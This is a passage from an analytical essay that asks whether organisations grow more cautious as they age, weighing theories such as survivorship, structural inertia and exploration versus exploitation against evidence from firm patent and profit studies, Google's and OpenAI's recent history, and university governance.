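Step 4 describes survivorship bias of the kind that Bezos mentioned, and the effect can be large. Suppose 500 flexible organisations and 500 inert ones open in the same year, and that each year 10% of the remaining flexible ones and 5% of the inert ones close. After 20 years, about 61 flexible and 179 inert ones are left, so three quarters of the survivors are inert. After 50 years, more than nine in ten are. Founding new organisations, rather than reforming the survivors, would restore the original mixture.

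This kind of selection works only if organisations close. Downs thought that bureaus rarely close, at least within any one historical era. If he was right, selection can't explain much about them.

Hannan and Freeman also assumed that an organisation's inertia grows with age, because staff learn their roles and outsiders get used to dealing with them, which makes the structure easier to reproduce. They expected larger organisations to be more inert too. A reorganisation can undo some of this inertia, but it also breaks up the routines that made the organisation reliable, so for a while the organisation is as likely to fail as a much younger one.

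Structural inertia differs from institutional risk aversion. An oil company might drill exploratory wells in the same way for 60 years, knowing that most will be dry. It takes large risks every year, but it would be very slow to turn itself into a solar-power company. The theory gives a good reason to expect old organisations to be slow to change what they are, but a much weaker reason to expect them to refuse risky projects of a familiar kind.

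### What experience teaches

James March argued in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) that learning itself can make an organisation conservative. Improving what already works (exploitation) usually brings benefits soon and fairly predictably, while searching for something new (exploration) brings them later, if at all. An organisation that does more of whatever has worked recently will therefore drift towards exploitation. Practice then makes it better at what it already does, so alternatives look worse by comparison.

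For example, suppose a laboratory can produce ten results a year with its present method. A new method would produce six in its first year and two more each year after that, until it reached 14. If the laboratory switches now, it will catch up by the end of the fifth year and be ahead from then on. But if it waits until practice has raised the old method to 13 results a year, the same new method will produce 16 fewer results than the old one over the first four years and then only one more each year, so catching up will take 20 years. A laboratory that compared only next year's results would not switch in either case.

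March also used a computer simulation in which an organisation's members learn from its shared beliefs, while those beliefs are updated by copying the members who know best. If members learn too quickly, they all agree before they have found the right answers, and the organisation can learn nothing more from them. When March made the outside world keep changing, the beliefs of an organisation whose members were never replaced gradually became less accurate. A moderate flow of newcomers prevented this. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but were more likely to know something that the organisation didn't. This gives another reason for Downs's exception about turnover.

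The drift towards exploitation depends on how long an organisation has used one method and how well the method has worked. A company that changed its business last year may have little to unlearn, even if it is a century old. Organisations can also resist the drift by setting aside money that staff can spend only on exploration.

### When success makes exploring expensive

In an essay on decadence, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026) asks why successful organisations don't keep succeeding. Some decline because their luck runs out, but Millidge thinks this can't be the full explanation, because success brings money, staff and customers, which should help to produce more success. Something that grows along with the organisation must therefore be working against it.

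Millidge's main suggestion is that older organisations take fewer risks because of opportunity cost, the value of what people could have done with the same time. Suppose ten engineers could spend a month on a long shot with a 5% chance of earning £20 million, which is worth £1 million on average. In a start-up with no customers, their month might otherwise bring in £100,000, so they should try it. In a company where a month's work on existing products brings in £2 million, they shouldn't, even though this makes the company look more timid than the start-up.

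The argument works only if the long shot needs something that money can't easily buy, such as the attention of senior people. Otherwise the company could hire another ten engineers and do both. Millidge seems to have limited attention in mind. He describes managers with 50 people to meet and impatient customers with billion-dollar contracts, and says that in his own work, administration usually falls to the one person who knows enough to do it.

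Missed opportunities can also ruin an organisation. In a stable world, it makes sense to explore widely at first and less as the best options become clear. If the world keeps changing, an organisation that has stopped exploring won't notice that its best option has become a bad one, even though each of its decisions can still be sensible. Millidge adds that shareholders may not mind, because they can own shares in both a declining company that pays them well and the start-up replacing it. This is a serious argument against premise 3 for companies with many shareholders, since the owners may want the company to be cautious. It doesn't apply to organisations without owners.

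This mechanism depends on success, and losing a big customer would quickly reverse it. Millidge's other suggestion depends mainly on size, and its effects are delayed. In a small organisation, people do well only if the whole organisation does. Once its survival looks safe, they get ahead by beating their colleagues. A Roman emperor, for instance, had more to fear from a popular general of his own than from the Goths taking a remote province. Self-serving behaviour takes time to spread, so an organisation may grow far beyond the size it can sustain and then shrink suddenly. Millidge calls the essay speculative, and it offers no measurements.

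### Decay in firms, software and organisms

The economist Robin Hanson argues on his blog Overcoming Bias that complex systems such as firms, software and living things decay because they adapt. Each adaptation changes the way many parts fit together, so nobody can later replace one part on its own, as the owner of a chair can replace a worn part. A company might write a special discount into its billing system for one customer, then build its sales reports around the discount and its bonuses around the reports. Ten years later, nobody would dare to change the discount because the reports and bonuses depend on it.

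Programmers fight this by refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. Some say they have stopped the decay completely, but Hanson thinks they have mostly done so in small, simple systems, in stable conditions, or with an enormous amount of work. He likewise expects that organisations can be renewed, but that doing so is rarely worth the effort. The one clear exception he sees is some generalist species, which have kept adapting over vast stretches of time. He suspects that their adaptability has continually come with large disadvantages.

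The comparison is suggestive, but it isn't evidence that firms decay for the same reason. A company, unlike an animal, can replace all its staff or sell half of itself. Hanson also says he knows of no data on whether cities, nations or professions age.

Hanson's account conflicts with that of Hannan and Freeman, who expected a reorganisation to make an old organisation more like a young one. If Hanson is right, any reorganisation short of a complete redesign adds another layer of complications and makes the next reorganisation harder.

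### Conservative from the start

Some organisations may look old-fashioned because of when they began. Freddi's *Historical constraints on administrative performance* (1982) traced the civil services of France, Italy and the German-speaking countries to the absolute monarchs of the 17th and 18th centuries, who built strict hierarchies because they wanted central control. They recruited educated young people with no work experience, trained them on the job and promoted them slowly. Freddi thought this method, which was still in use when he wrote, might be the most foolproof way of resisting change that anyone had devised. Britain's professional civil service began under a liberal government and America's in a mass democracy, and he thought each still reflected its origins.

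Freddi also described something like Hanson's decay. Reformers had added new arrangements on top of old ones, and the oldest administrations had the most layers. But a civil service that was rigid in 1750 and is rigid now hasn't become more conservative with age. Researchers can't separate the effects of founding date and age by comparing organisations in a single year, because every organisation founded in 1900 turned 126 in 2026. They would have to compare organisations at the same age in different periods, such as a ministry founded in 1800 and an agency founded in 1950, each when it was 50 years old.

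Caution may be part of organised life in general. Herbert Kaufman's *The Limits of Organizational Change* (1971) argues that people need some settled arrangements and that all arrangements have unpleasant features, so most people prefer the faults they know to faults they don't. Doing nothing is also easier than doing something. These reasons for caution would apply to a young organisation almost as much as to an old one.

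### How to tell the mechanisms apart

Several of these mechanisms could operate at once, but each implies something that the others don't:

| Mechanism | What it runs on | What would reverse it | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules from past cases | Age and size together | Deleting rules | Caution falls when rules go, though the staff stay the same |
| Staff who want security | Slowing growth | New growth | An old organisation becomes bolder when promotions pick up |
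| Staff who age together | Time since the last burst of hiring | Retirements | Caution rises and falls over a few decades |
| Survival of the inert | Age, through the closure of flexible rivals | Founding new organisations | Older organisations are more inert, but no single one becomes so |
| Settled routines | Age and size | Reorganisation, at some risk | Inertia falls after a reorganisation |
| Learning from experience | Time and success with one method | Newcomers, or money reserved for exploring | Only unfamiliar work suffers |
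| Opportunity cost | Success | Loss of the main business | Caution falls when demand falls, at any age |
| Internal rivalry | Size, after a delay | Probably a threat to everyone's survival | Performance keeps falling after growth has stopped |
| Decay through adaptation | Number of past changes | Complete redesign | A much-altered organisation is harder to change than a little-altered one of the same age |
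| Founding era | Date of foundation | Replacing the original design | Organisations differ by period even at the same age |

The mechanisms closest to pure age effects are the selective survival of organisations that change little and the hardening of routines over time. Both concern slowness to change more than refusal to take risks. The other mechanisms could make a young organisation timid or leave an old one bold. Researchers have tested some of these predictions using patents and company deaths, but a study that records only age and caution can't show which mechanism is responsible.

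### Skill, slack and security

Age could also make an organisation bolder. Old organisations have had longer to acquire skill, and the successful ones have slack, meaning more money and staff than they need to operate. They may also be secure enough to survive a failure that would close a start-up. Downs and Millidge both accept part of this argument. Downs thought that bureaus become more efficient with age, and Millidge begins with the advantages that success brings.

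Skill gained from experience can make a risky project worth trying. A £1 million project that would return £8 million isn't worth trying if it has a 10% chance of success, but it is if experience raises the chance to 15%. March's argument implies that this benefit applies only to work similar to what the organisation already does. A century of testing medicines should make a drug company better at choosing which risky drugs to test, but no better at designing computer chips.

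Slack and security can support exploration. Researchers at Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947 while working for AT&T, an American telephone company that was then 62 years old and had a near-monopoly. Few start-ups could have paid for years of research into the physics of solids. But slack doesn't determine how managers will use it, and it can also fund layers of review, as Seshadri said of Google's advertising income.

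Security can also lead an established organisation to take too much risk. Kling worked until the 1990s at Freddie Mac, a company that Congress created in 1970 to buy home loans from banks. About ten years after he left, it moved into much riskier mortgages despite its age and its rules. In his account, ambitious colleagues saw a chance to make their names by leading new ventures, while others sincerely believed that they were helping people who had struggled to get a loan. The company could still borrow cheaply because investors widely assumed that the government would rescue it if it failed. The gamble ended disastrously, and the government took control of the company in 2008.

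Success gives an organisation slack, which encourages risk-taking, but also raises its opportunity cost, which discourages it. Comparing rich organisations with poor ones would mix the two effects, but windfalls could help to separate them. If an old research institute receives a large gift with no conditions, it has more slack, but its staff's time is worth no more than before. If demand for its existing services doubles instead, it has more money and its staff's time is worth more. If the institute became bolder after the gift but more cautious after the rise in demand, its caution would come from opportunity cost and have little to do with its age.

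## What the evidence on firms shows

Such windfalls are rare, so most researchers who study ageing firms use records of patents, profits and closures instead. The large studies can show whether firms change as they get older. But none of them counts the projects that firms turned down, so they give only indirect evidence for premise 2, that more rules and approvals lead organisations to reject more risky work.

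### More patents, but closer to home

Jesper Sørensen and Toby Stuart published the best-known study of firm age and invention in 2000, covering semiconductor and biotechnology firms. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Aging, obsolescence, and organizational innovation*, older firms obtained more patents than younger firms of the same size. But these patents built more on the firms' own earlier work and on older technology, and had less influence on other companies' later inventions. Sørensen and Stuart concluded that practice makes a firm more efficient but also ties it to one area, which is a problem in fast-moving industries.

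The firms were inventing more than before, but their inventions were more familiar. March's account of learning predicts this, and it doesn't look much like an old company where nothing gets approved.

Later work on listed American firms mostly agrees. Balasubramanian and Lee (2008), in *Firm age and innovation*, found that the technical quality of patents falls as firms age, especially in fields where technology is changing fast. Each extra year of age cut the effect of additional research spending on a firm's market value by more than 3%. *Age of U.S. public firms, proximity to the past patent portfolio* found that sticking to the same technologies explains part of the decline. Firms that stayed close to their past work produced more inventions of lower quality.

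In *Age-Related Structural Inertia*, Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos (2015) combined the quantity and novelty of a firm's patents in a single number, the speed at which the firm moves through the space of possible patents. Each patent cites earlier ones, which belong to 2,458 technology subclasses. The distance between two patents is the number of subclasses cited by only one of them. If the first cites subclasses A, B and C and the second cites B, C, D and E, the distance is three. A firm's speed in a given year depends on how far its new patents are from those it already had. If it has no new patents, its speed is zero.

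Le Mens and colleagues measured this for 61 of Sørensen and Stuart's biotechnology firms from 1987 to 1994. Speed fell with age up to about 20 years, and very few of the firms were older than that. A typical firm slowed by about six points between the ages of two and ten. But when they compared different firms in the same year, the ten-year-olds were only about two points slower than the two-year-olds.

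Each comparison mixes the effect of age with something else. In the first, firms get older as the calendar advances, so anything that slowed the whole industry after 1987 would look like an effect of age. The second avoids that problem, but the older firms may have differed from the younger ones from the start. Speed falls with age in both comparisons, which supports an effect of age, but the size of that effect is very uncertain.

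The measure is also biased towards finding that firms slow down, because it averages over all of a firm's patents, including the old ones, which haven't moved. If a firm with four patents adds one that is ten points away from the nearest of them, its speed is 10 ÷ 5, or 2. If a firm with 39 patents does the same, its speed is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. Le Mens and colleagues adjusted for the number of patents each firm held and report similar results with other ways of calculating speed. But their adjustment assumes that each extra patent has the same effect, so it probably removes only part of the bias.

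One suggested explanation is that firms slow down because people resist changing arrangements they have lived with for a long time. Everyone in a new firm is a newcomer, so the average length of service rises for a while even if the same share of staff leaves every year, and resistance rises with it. Change then slows, which gives people longer to get used to whatever remains. Firms with high staff turnover should slow down less. Patent data can't show whether a firm's staff resisted change.

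### Profits after listing

*Firm Age and Performance* (Loderer and Waelchli, 2010), the largest study of age and profitability, followed 10,930 listed American companies between 1978 and 2004 and compared each one's profitability with the median for its industry in the same year. Over the first 20 years after a company joined the stock market, its return on assets (profit as a percentage of what it owns) fell by 3.3 percentage points relative to its industry. Its costs rose, its sales grew more slowly and it invested less.

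The decline also appeared among the very large companies in the S&P 500, and it persisted after Loderer and Waelchli allowed for company size and the ages of directors and chief executives. Appointing a new chief executive didn't seem to stop it. Utilities' return on assets instead rose with age, possibly because older utilities had more influence over regulators. Companies that were less profitable than their industry when they listed tended to improve for about nine years before declining.

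Caution may not be the main cause. Loderer and Waelchli found that companies had almost three more directors 30 years after listing than comparable companies had five years after listing. Chief executives' pay also rose with the company's age. In the tenth year after listing, they earned about $80,000 more than others in their industry, in 1978 dollars. Median pay was $328,000. Loderer and Waelchli think that insiders get better at taking money and comfort from a firm as it ages. This resembles the internal rivalry that Millidge described, and it doesn't require insiders to be cautious.

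Companies also tend to list when they are doing unusually well. Such results are usually partly luck, so more ordinary ones tend to follow, an effect called regression to the mean. If a company has an equal chance of earning a 15% or 5% return each year and lists only after a 15% year, its return will average 10% from then on, a fall of a third, even though nothing about the company has changed.

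Regression to the mean can also produce the common story that start-ups become less innovative as they grow. Suppose 1,000 start-ups each launch a product, and any product by any company has a 5% chance of being a hit. About 50 of the start-ups have a hit and grow into large companies, and few people remember the 950 whose products failed. When those 50 launch a second product, only two or three of them will have another hit. The rest will seem to have lost their talent for innovation, even though their chances were the same both times.

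Loderer and Waelchli reply that good timing can't explain a decline that continues for 20 years, and they are probably right about the later years. They also get similar results when they count a company's age from its incorporation instead of its listing. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their records of each company still begin when it lists, and its measured age rises by one each year whichever date they count from.

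In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), Shai Bernstein dealt better with timing by comparing American companies that joined the stock market with similar ones that applied but withdrew because share prices fell in the next two months. Those falls had little to do with the quality of the companies' research. Listing reduced the quality of a company's patents by about 40%, as measured by later citations, but didn't reduce their number. Skilled inventors left and those who stayed produced less valuable work, while the companies bought more inventions from outside.

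Bernstein's method provides little evidence about companies that would have listed whatever the market did. But it provides stronger causal evidence than the studies of age, and the cause he identified was a change of ownership. Patent quality fell within about five years, far too quickly for the cause to be rules built up over generations. Some of the decline that Loderer and Waelchli attribute to age may therefore be an effect of listing, particularly since profitability fell fastest in the first few years.

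Pressure from investors can also push managers towards familiar work. Loderer, Stulz and Waelchli argue that older firms lose value because their managers concentrate on the existing business and neglect new opportunities. They found that the threat of a takeover speeds up this decline, since outsiders can easily judge the existing business but may wait years to see the results of a new one. If so, making managers more answerable to shareholders could make a company more conservative.

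### Why a large firm might hire an inventor and shelve the idea

Even a company that reviews new ideas quickly and fairly may have a good reason to reject one that would replace a product it already makes money from. In *Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone?*, Akcigit and Goldschlag (2023) model this.

Suppose an established company will earn $10 million from an old product. An inventor has an idea for a better version, which would earn $12 million but cost $5 million to launch. A start-up with no existing product would launch it, make $7 million and take the whole market. The established company would also make $7 million by launching it, but would lose the $10 million from the old product, so it would prefer that nobody launched it. It can therefore pay the inventor up to $10 million to come and work on something else, while the start-up can pay at most $7 million. If the inventor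 and the company have equal bargaining power, they will settle on $8.5 million.

The company in this example rejects the idea because doing so serves its own goals, not because anyone is timid or obsessed with procedure. The example is therefore not a case of institutional risk aversion and doesn't support premise 3. The decision is still bad for customers, who never get the better product.

The model predicts that inventors who join established firms will earn more and invent less than those who join young ones. Akcigit and Goldschlag tested this with the employment records of about 760,000 American inventors. They counted a firm as an incumbent if it was at least 21 years old and had at least 1,000 employees, and as young if it was no more than five years old. They then paired inventors who joined incumbents with inventors who joined young firms, matching them on age and on their records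 over the previous four years. After the move, the inventors at incumbents earned 12.6% more than their counterparts. They applied for 6% fewer patents, and each patent received about 11% fewer citations. They were also considerably more likely to cite their new employer's earlier patents.

That last result could arise simply because an old firm has more of its own patents to cite. The same objection applies to Sørensen and Stuart's finding that older firms build on their own work. Akcigit and Goldschlag tested this explanation by simulating inventors who chose their citations at random within each area of technology. The simulated difference was less than a tenth of the real one, so the number of patents a firm has explains very little of the real difference.

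The inventors' records also show regression to the mean. To be included, an inventor had to have patented something in the four years before the move, so the sample favours people who had just done well. Patent applications then fell by about 21% among those who joined young firms and about 27% among those who joined incumbents. Since most of the fall also happened at young firms, the whole 27% can't be attributed to the incumbents.

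The remaining difference fits the model, but it doesn't prove that firms shelve ideas. Akcigit and Goldschlag don't claim that the estimates are causal. Someone who wants a quieter life may choose a large, secure employer, and matching inventors on past work wouldn't account for that. They also considered whether bureaucracy might explain the difference by making new recruits fit into existing projects. They reasoned that recruits would then patent more often in fields new to them, but found that inventors at incumbents did so slightly less often. This is a weak test, because a bureaucracy that discourages unfamiliar work would have the same effect. Because the incumbents were both old and large, the study can't show whether age or size made the difference.

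### Where breakthroughs come from

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) found that large firms produce most breakthroughs. We would expect them to produce few if they suppressed or avoided original work. Goldschlag worked on both studies. For this one, the researchers linked American patents to nearly all private employers in the country from 1977 onwards, including firms too small to be listed. They scored each patent by how much its text differed from earlier patents and resembled later ones. Breakthroughs were the patents that scored in the top 5% of all those since 1836, after adjusting for differences between years.

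The table gives the percentage of each total that came from firms with at least 10,000 workers.

| | 1977–79 | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 25 | 24 | 24 | 27 | 28 |
| Patents | 58 | 58 | 49 | 49 | 48 |
| Citations by other firms | 58 | 55 | 47 | 48 | 49 |
| Breakthroughs | 70 | 60 | 57 | 65 | 67 |

In the 2000s, a patent from one of these firms was about twice as likely to be a breakthrough as a patent from a smaller firm. This is evidence against the idea that size makes a firm incapable of original work. The breakthrough figures in the last column are less certain because they cover only 2010 and 2011. Researchers have to wait several years to see which patents later ones resemble.

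Part of the advantage may come from the definition, because a large firm that invents something new often patents many variations on it, which could make the original look more influential. Counting only citations by other firms avoids this problem, and on that measure the largest firms' patents were only about average. Some firms may also be large because they had breakthroughs earlier. Fort and colleagues suggest that a few of the most inventive companies of the 1990s grew into today's technology giants.

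By age, however, the firms with the most breakthroughs relative to their patents were neither very young nor very old. In the most recent period, firms aged 11 to 15 produced 14% of breakthroughs but only 6% of patents. Firms up to ten years old produced 10% of breakthroughs and 13% of patents. Firms that already existed when the records began, which were more than 30 years old by this period, produced 48% of breakthroughs and 55% of patents. Most of the firms aged 11 to 15 started between 1995 and 2000, just after a surge of breakthroughs in computing, so their results may be due more to when they started than to their age.

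Taken together, these figures suggest that size and age can work in opposite directions, at least for the most novel inventions.

Large firms also spend a great deal on research. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Product Innovations by Young and Small Firms* (2019), a US government report, found that small firms produce more innovation per dollar of research spending than large ones, and young firms more than old ones. The advantage of being small shrinks as a firm ages. This is consistent with the figures on breakthroughs, because large firms can produce most of the breakthroughs while getting less for each dollar. But small firms' accounts may understate their research spending, which would make them look more efficient than they are. In a company of 15 people, an engineer might improve the product between calls to customers, and nobody would record that time as research.

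The report also found that in 2002, firms with fewer than 500 employees had about 10 products on average and larger firms had about 21. Small firms therefore had far more products per employee. But this ratio is a poor measure of originality, since even a very small firm needs something to sell, and a large firm may employ thousands of people to make one complicated product.

### Whether old firms die sooner

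In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) examined more than 25,000 listed North American companies between 1950 and 2009 and found that the death rate was about the same at every age. If age made firms seriously worse at their work, the rate should rise as they get older. About half of the companies disappeared within ten years of listing, whatever their industry, and about half of the survivors in the next ten, a rate of nearly 7% a year. However, these deaths include takeovers, and a buyer may have wanted a company because it was doing well.

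Studies disagree about how a firm's risk of failure changes with age. In American government figures, about a fifth of new businesses close in their first year and about half within five years, after which closures become less common. Josef Brüderl and Rudolf Schüssler (1990) found that the risk for West German firms rose at first and then fell, perhaps because a new firm can live on its starting money for a while. David Barron, Elizabeth West and Michael Hannan (1994) studied New York City credit unions from 1914 to 1990 and found that the risk rose with age once they allowed for size.

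These studies looked at different kinds of organisation at different stages. A typical company in Loderer and Waelchli's data listed eight years after incorporation, so studies of listed companies miss most of the early deaths. Results also depend on the period studied. *On the Mortality of Companies* used groups of more than 500,000 start-ups, beginning with those founded in 1994, and found that they lasted longer than businesses did from 1947 to 1954.

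Survivorship bias makes all these figures harder to interpret. Suppose half of all new firms are weak and close at a rate of 20% a year, while the other half are strong and close at 5% a year. The overall death rate starts at 12.5%. Ten years later most of the weak firms have gone and the rate is about 7%, although no firm has become safer. If each firm also became more fragile as it aged, the overall rate could stay flat. The constant rate that Daepp and colleagues found therefore doesn't rule out that firms become more fragile with age.

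Old firms usually look better than they otherwise would because the worst have already closed. Loderer and Waelchli considered whether takeovers might have the opposite effect. If buyers take over most of the weak young firms but leave the weak old ones alone, the remaining young firms will perform better on average, even if no firm gets worse with age. Loderer and Waelchli tested this by looking only at firms with above-median profitability, which should be less likely to be weeded out by takeovers, and found much the same decline. But firms chosen because they are doing well tend to regress to the mean whatever their age, so this doesn't settle the matter.

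The evidence for premise 1, that organisations add rules and approvals as they age, is thin because these studies measured what firms produced, not how they made decisions. There is better evidence that firms drift towards familiar work, although it comes mainly from listed companies and patents.

### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google is often cited as a large company that became too cautious. By 2021 its researchers had built a fluent chatbot called LaMDA, but Google didn't release it to the public. Two of LaMDA's creators, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left that year to found their own chatbot company. In November 2022 OpenAI, which then had a few hundred employees, released ChatGPT. Soon afterwards Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that Google had to be more careful than a small start-up because wrong answers could do more damage to its reputation.

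Dean had a point. When Google hurriedly announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, an advertisement showed it making a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day. But Google also made most of its money from advertisements next to search results, and people might stop using search if a chatbot answered their questions. The delay therefore fits Akcigit and Goldschlag's model about as well as it fits fear of embarrassment or too many approvals.

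Google then changed quickly. In April 2023 it merged its two main AI laboratories, and its co-founder Sergey Brin returned to work on its models. In 2024 it brought Shazeer back in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. Gemini 3, released in November 2025, did so well in comparisons that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared an emergency at the company.

By then Google was three years older than when ChatGPT appeared and still had roughly 190,000 employees, so neither age nor size can explain why it became bolder. The threat to its search business probably mattered a great deal, because Google now stood to lose more by waiting. But the reorganisation and Brin's return came at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Google's wealth also helped, as few start-ups could have afforded the spending needed to catch up after falling behind.

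### OpenAI while it was growing

OpenAI may be an example of Downs's exception, that organisations can avoid becoming conservative while they grow very rapidly. Calvin French-Owen, who worked there as an engineer for about a year, published an account in July 2025. While he was there, the company grew from about 1,000 people to more than 3,000. He wrote that people with good ideas could start work without asking permission, and that several teams might build versions of the same thing before anyone chose between them. His own team built and launched Codex, a tool that writes software, in seven weeks. The growth also kept disrupting communication and reporting lines, and led different teams to write the same basic code several times over.

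This is what Downs would expect, but OpenAI was also less than ten years old and one of its founders was still in charge. A century-old company that tripled its staff in a year would be a much better test. French-Owen had also founded a company, and he may have been unusually good at getting things done without permission.

Jerry Tworek's departure from OpenAI in January 2026 suggests that rapid growth gives a company only limited protection against the effects of ageing. Tworek, who had helped to lead OpenAI's work on models that reason step by step, left after nearly seven years and said he wanted to pursue kinds of research that were hard to do there. One researcher's reason for leaving is weak evidence, but it doesn't contradict French-Owen's account, because a company can launch products very quickly while leaving less room for research that doesn't fit its plans. If that happened at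 OpenAI, growth kept its decisions fast but didn't prevent the drift towards familiar work that Sørensen and Stuart found in older firms.

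## Whether universities are the same kind of organisation

Tworek left OpenAI to pursue research that didn't fit there. A professor could usually pursue such research without leaving, because universities let their academics choose most of their own topics. Universities also differ from the firms in these studies in other ways, and premise 4 holds only if the differences don't affect how cautious an organisation becomes.

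### Long lives and secure jobs

Clark Kerr, who led the University of California in the 1960s, counted about 85 institutions in the Western world that had survived in recognisable form since 1520. About 70 of them were universities. Listed companies have roughly an even chance of disappearing within ten years.

Hannan and Freeman thought old organisations were inert partly because their more flexible rivals had closed. Universities seldom close, so this is unlikely to explain much about the old ones. Hannan and Freeman's other explanation, that routines become harder to change over time, could still apply.

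Security also weakens one good reason for caution, the risk of ruin. A start-up may be right to refuse a gamble that could ruin it, but a failed research project is very unlikely to ruin Oxford. But a secure organisation is also under less pressure to correct its mistakes. Google changed course within months when ChatGPT threatened its main business, while a university that misses a new field loses some prestige and may take decades to notice.

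Tenure is a permanent post that a university can end only for a serious reason. It protects people who disagree with their colleagues and removes much of the career risk that made Thaler's publishing managers timid. Giorgio Tripodi and colleagues tested its effects in *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2025), using the records of more than 12,000 American academics. People published at an increasing rate until just before they got tenure. Afterwards they did more novel work but wrote fewer highly cited papers. The timing of the change matched the year of tenure even among people at the same career stage, which suggests that job security mattered more than getting older.

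A tenured professor has more freedom than most managers, but only after several years of scrutiny. The difference between universities and firms is also smaller outside America. Britain abolished tenure for new appointments in 1988, though it kept legal protection for academics who express unpopular opinions.

### Departments that hardly direct one another

In 1976 the psychologist Karl Weick described schools and similar organisations as loosely coupled, meaning that their parts affect one another only weakly, slowly or occasionally. His essay opens with James March's image of a football match on a round, sloping field with several goals, where people join and leave when they like, throw in extra balls and claim any goal as their own (quoted in Labaree, 2023, *Educational Organizations as Loosely-Coupled Systems*).

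Weick thought that a loosely coupled organisation can adapt to local conditions, and that a failure in one part tends to stay there. Such an organisation can also preserve unusual ideas that a more uniform one would have eliminated. In a passage reprinted in Resilience's *Transition and loosely coupled systems* (2010), Weick called this "cultural insurance", because an idea that is useless today may be valuable when conditions change. The drawback is that good ideas, like failures, don't spread easily. Labaree thinks this is why American school reformers have been so frustrated.

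Loose coupling makes premise 2 harder to apply to universities. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, a university deciding whether to take on an odd research project is closer to a polyarchy, where one approval is enough, than to a company that requires six sign-offs. Suppose a university has 40 departments that judge independently, each with a 5% chance of accepting the project. The chance that at least one accepts is 87%. If the project then needs approval from four central offices, each of which agrees nine times in ten, the chance falls to 57%, so most of the risk of rejection in this example comes from the shared offices. The true figures would be lower, since a researcher can approach only the few departments close to the subject.

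Like Meyer and Rowan, Weick thought that schools control who may teach much more tightly than the teaching itself. Similarly, professors need the approval of a long series of committees to be appointed and promoted, but they don't need approval for their next idea. If universities are too cautious, much of the caution probably comes from appointments and promotions, or from research funders.

The theory of loose coupling has limits. The sociologist Richard Ingersoll argued in *Loosely Coupled Organizations Revisited* that how loose a school looks depends on where and how one looks. Weick himself, in *Loose Coupling* (1988), said the idea had produced more discussion and less research than other theories of its time. He noted that people often assumed organisations start loose and become tightly coupled as they grow larger and older, which is close to premise 1. He thought they had neglected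 the possibility that an organisation could always be both loose and tight.

Universities do tighten central control where one department's mistake can hurt all the others. In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer, died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. The federal office that oversees research ethics then suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people for several days, including studies unrelated to asthma. After that, any university, old or new, had a good reason to check its researchers' ethics forms centrally.

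### Meetings that decide without solving anything

Universities have a reputation for endless committees. *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) offered an explanation, describing universities as "organised anarchies" in which goals are vague or conflicting, members don't fully understand how the organisation works, and people drift in and out of decisions.

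In an organised anarchy, problems, solutions, people and occasions to decide arrive more or less independently. Each decision is like a rubbish bin into which people throw whatever is on their minds. A meeting about a new laboratory may turn into an argument about parking and the low status of the chemistry department. Solutions can also come before problems, as when someone buys a computer and then looks for a use for it.

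Cohen and colleagues turned this into a computer simulation with ten people, ten decisions and 20 problems. To make a decision, people must put in enough energy to deal with every problem attached to it at the time. In each of 20 rounds, people and problems move to whichever available decision looks closest to completion.

In one version, each problem takes 2.2 units of energy and the group supplies 3.3 units a round. If everyone worked on a decision with five problems attached, they would need four rounds to finish. But if all five problems moved to another decision after the first round, the group would make the original decision at once, without solving any of them. Cohen and colleagues called this "flight". A group can also decide before any problem has become attached, which they called "oversight".

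Over 324 runs, the simulated groups made nine of their ten decisions on average but left 12.3 of the 20 problems unsolved, although they always had enough total energy to solve all 20. Only 40% of decisions solved any problems. The share was 26% when any problem could be raised in any decision, and 58% when each problem could be raised in only one. A strict rule about which problems may come up at which meeting would therefore help, although in the model it also meant that problems went longer without attention.

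The simulated groups decide almost everything put in front of them, and they have neither a dislike of risk nor an age, so this isn't a model of caution. A new university would behave like an old one if it had the same vague goals and overloaded staff. The model does explain how a good proposal can stall without anyone opposing it, because unrelated quarrels become attached to it. But Jonathan Bendor, Terry Moe and Kenneth Shotts argued in 2001 that the simulation matches the theory poorly. For example, solutions arrive independently in the theory, but in the program they are only a number that sets how much of people's energy is useful.

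Cohen and colleagues based the model on seven studies of universities, though they thought it described part of almost any organisation. Several other influential theories of organisations, including loose coupling, also grew out of research on education, according to a call for papers from Organization Studies. Universities and firms are therefore similar enough for some theories to apply to both, but that doesn't mean they are equally cautious.

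### A complaint from 1908

The complaint about universities is much older than these theories. In 1908 Francis Cornford, a Cambridge classicist, published *Microcosmographia Academica*, a mock guide for young academic politicians. He claimed that there was only one argument for doing something, and that all the others were for doing nothing.

The best known of these is the Principle of the Dangerous Precedent. It forbids an action that everyone admits is right, because people might later lack the courage to do right in a case that looks similar but is really different. Any unusual action is either wrong or a dangerous precedent, so "nothing should ever be done for the first time". The related Principle of the Wedge is that people should not act justly now in case others expect still more justice later.

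Cornford thought the motive behind both was fear. He also wrote that nobody on a university board could act without consulting at least 20 colleagues, each with a different reason for saying no. Final authority lay with the Senate, which consisted largely of elderly graduates who lived in country parsonages and knew little about the business they voted on.

This is satire, and it can't show how often Cambridge rejected good ideas, or whether it had been any bolder in 1700. But events at Cambridge in the spring of 1897 suggest that the caution was real but limited. In May the Senate voted against giving women the titles of degrees, and Cambridge didn't admit them to full degrees until 1948. Three weeks earlier, J. J. Thomson, who ran the university's physics laboratory, had announced the discovery of the electron. Reforms needed the consent of the Senate, whose voters included country clergymen,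 but Thomson could study cathode rays without it.

### Whose age matters

Cambridge was founded in 1209 and its computer science department in 1937. A 28-year-old researcher there might work on a technique younger than they are. If age makes research more conservative, the remedy depends on whether the cause is the age of the university, the department, the researcher or the technique.

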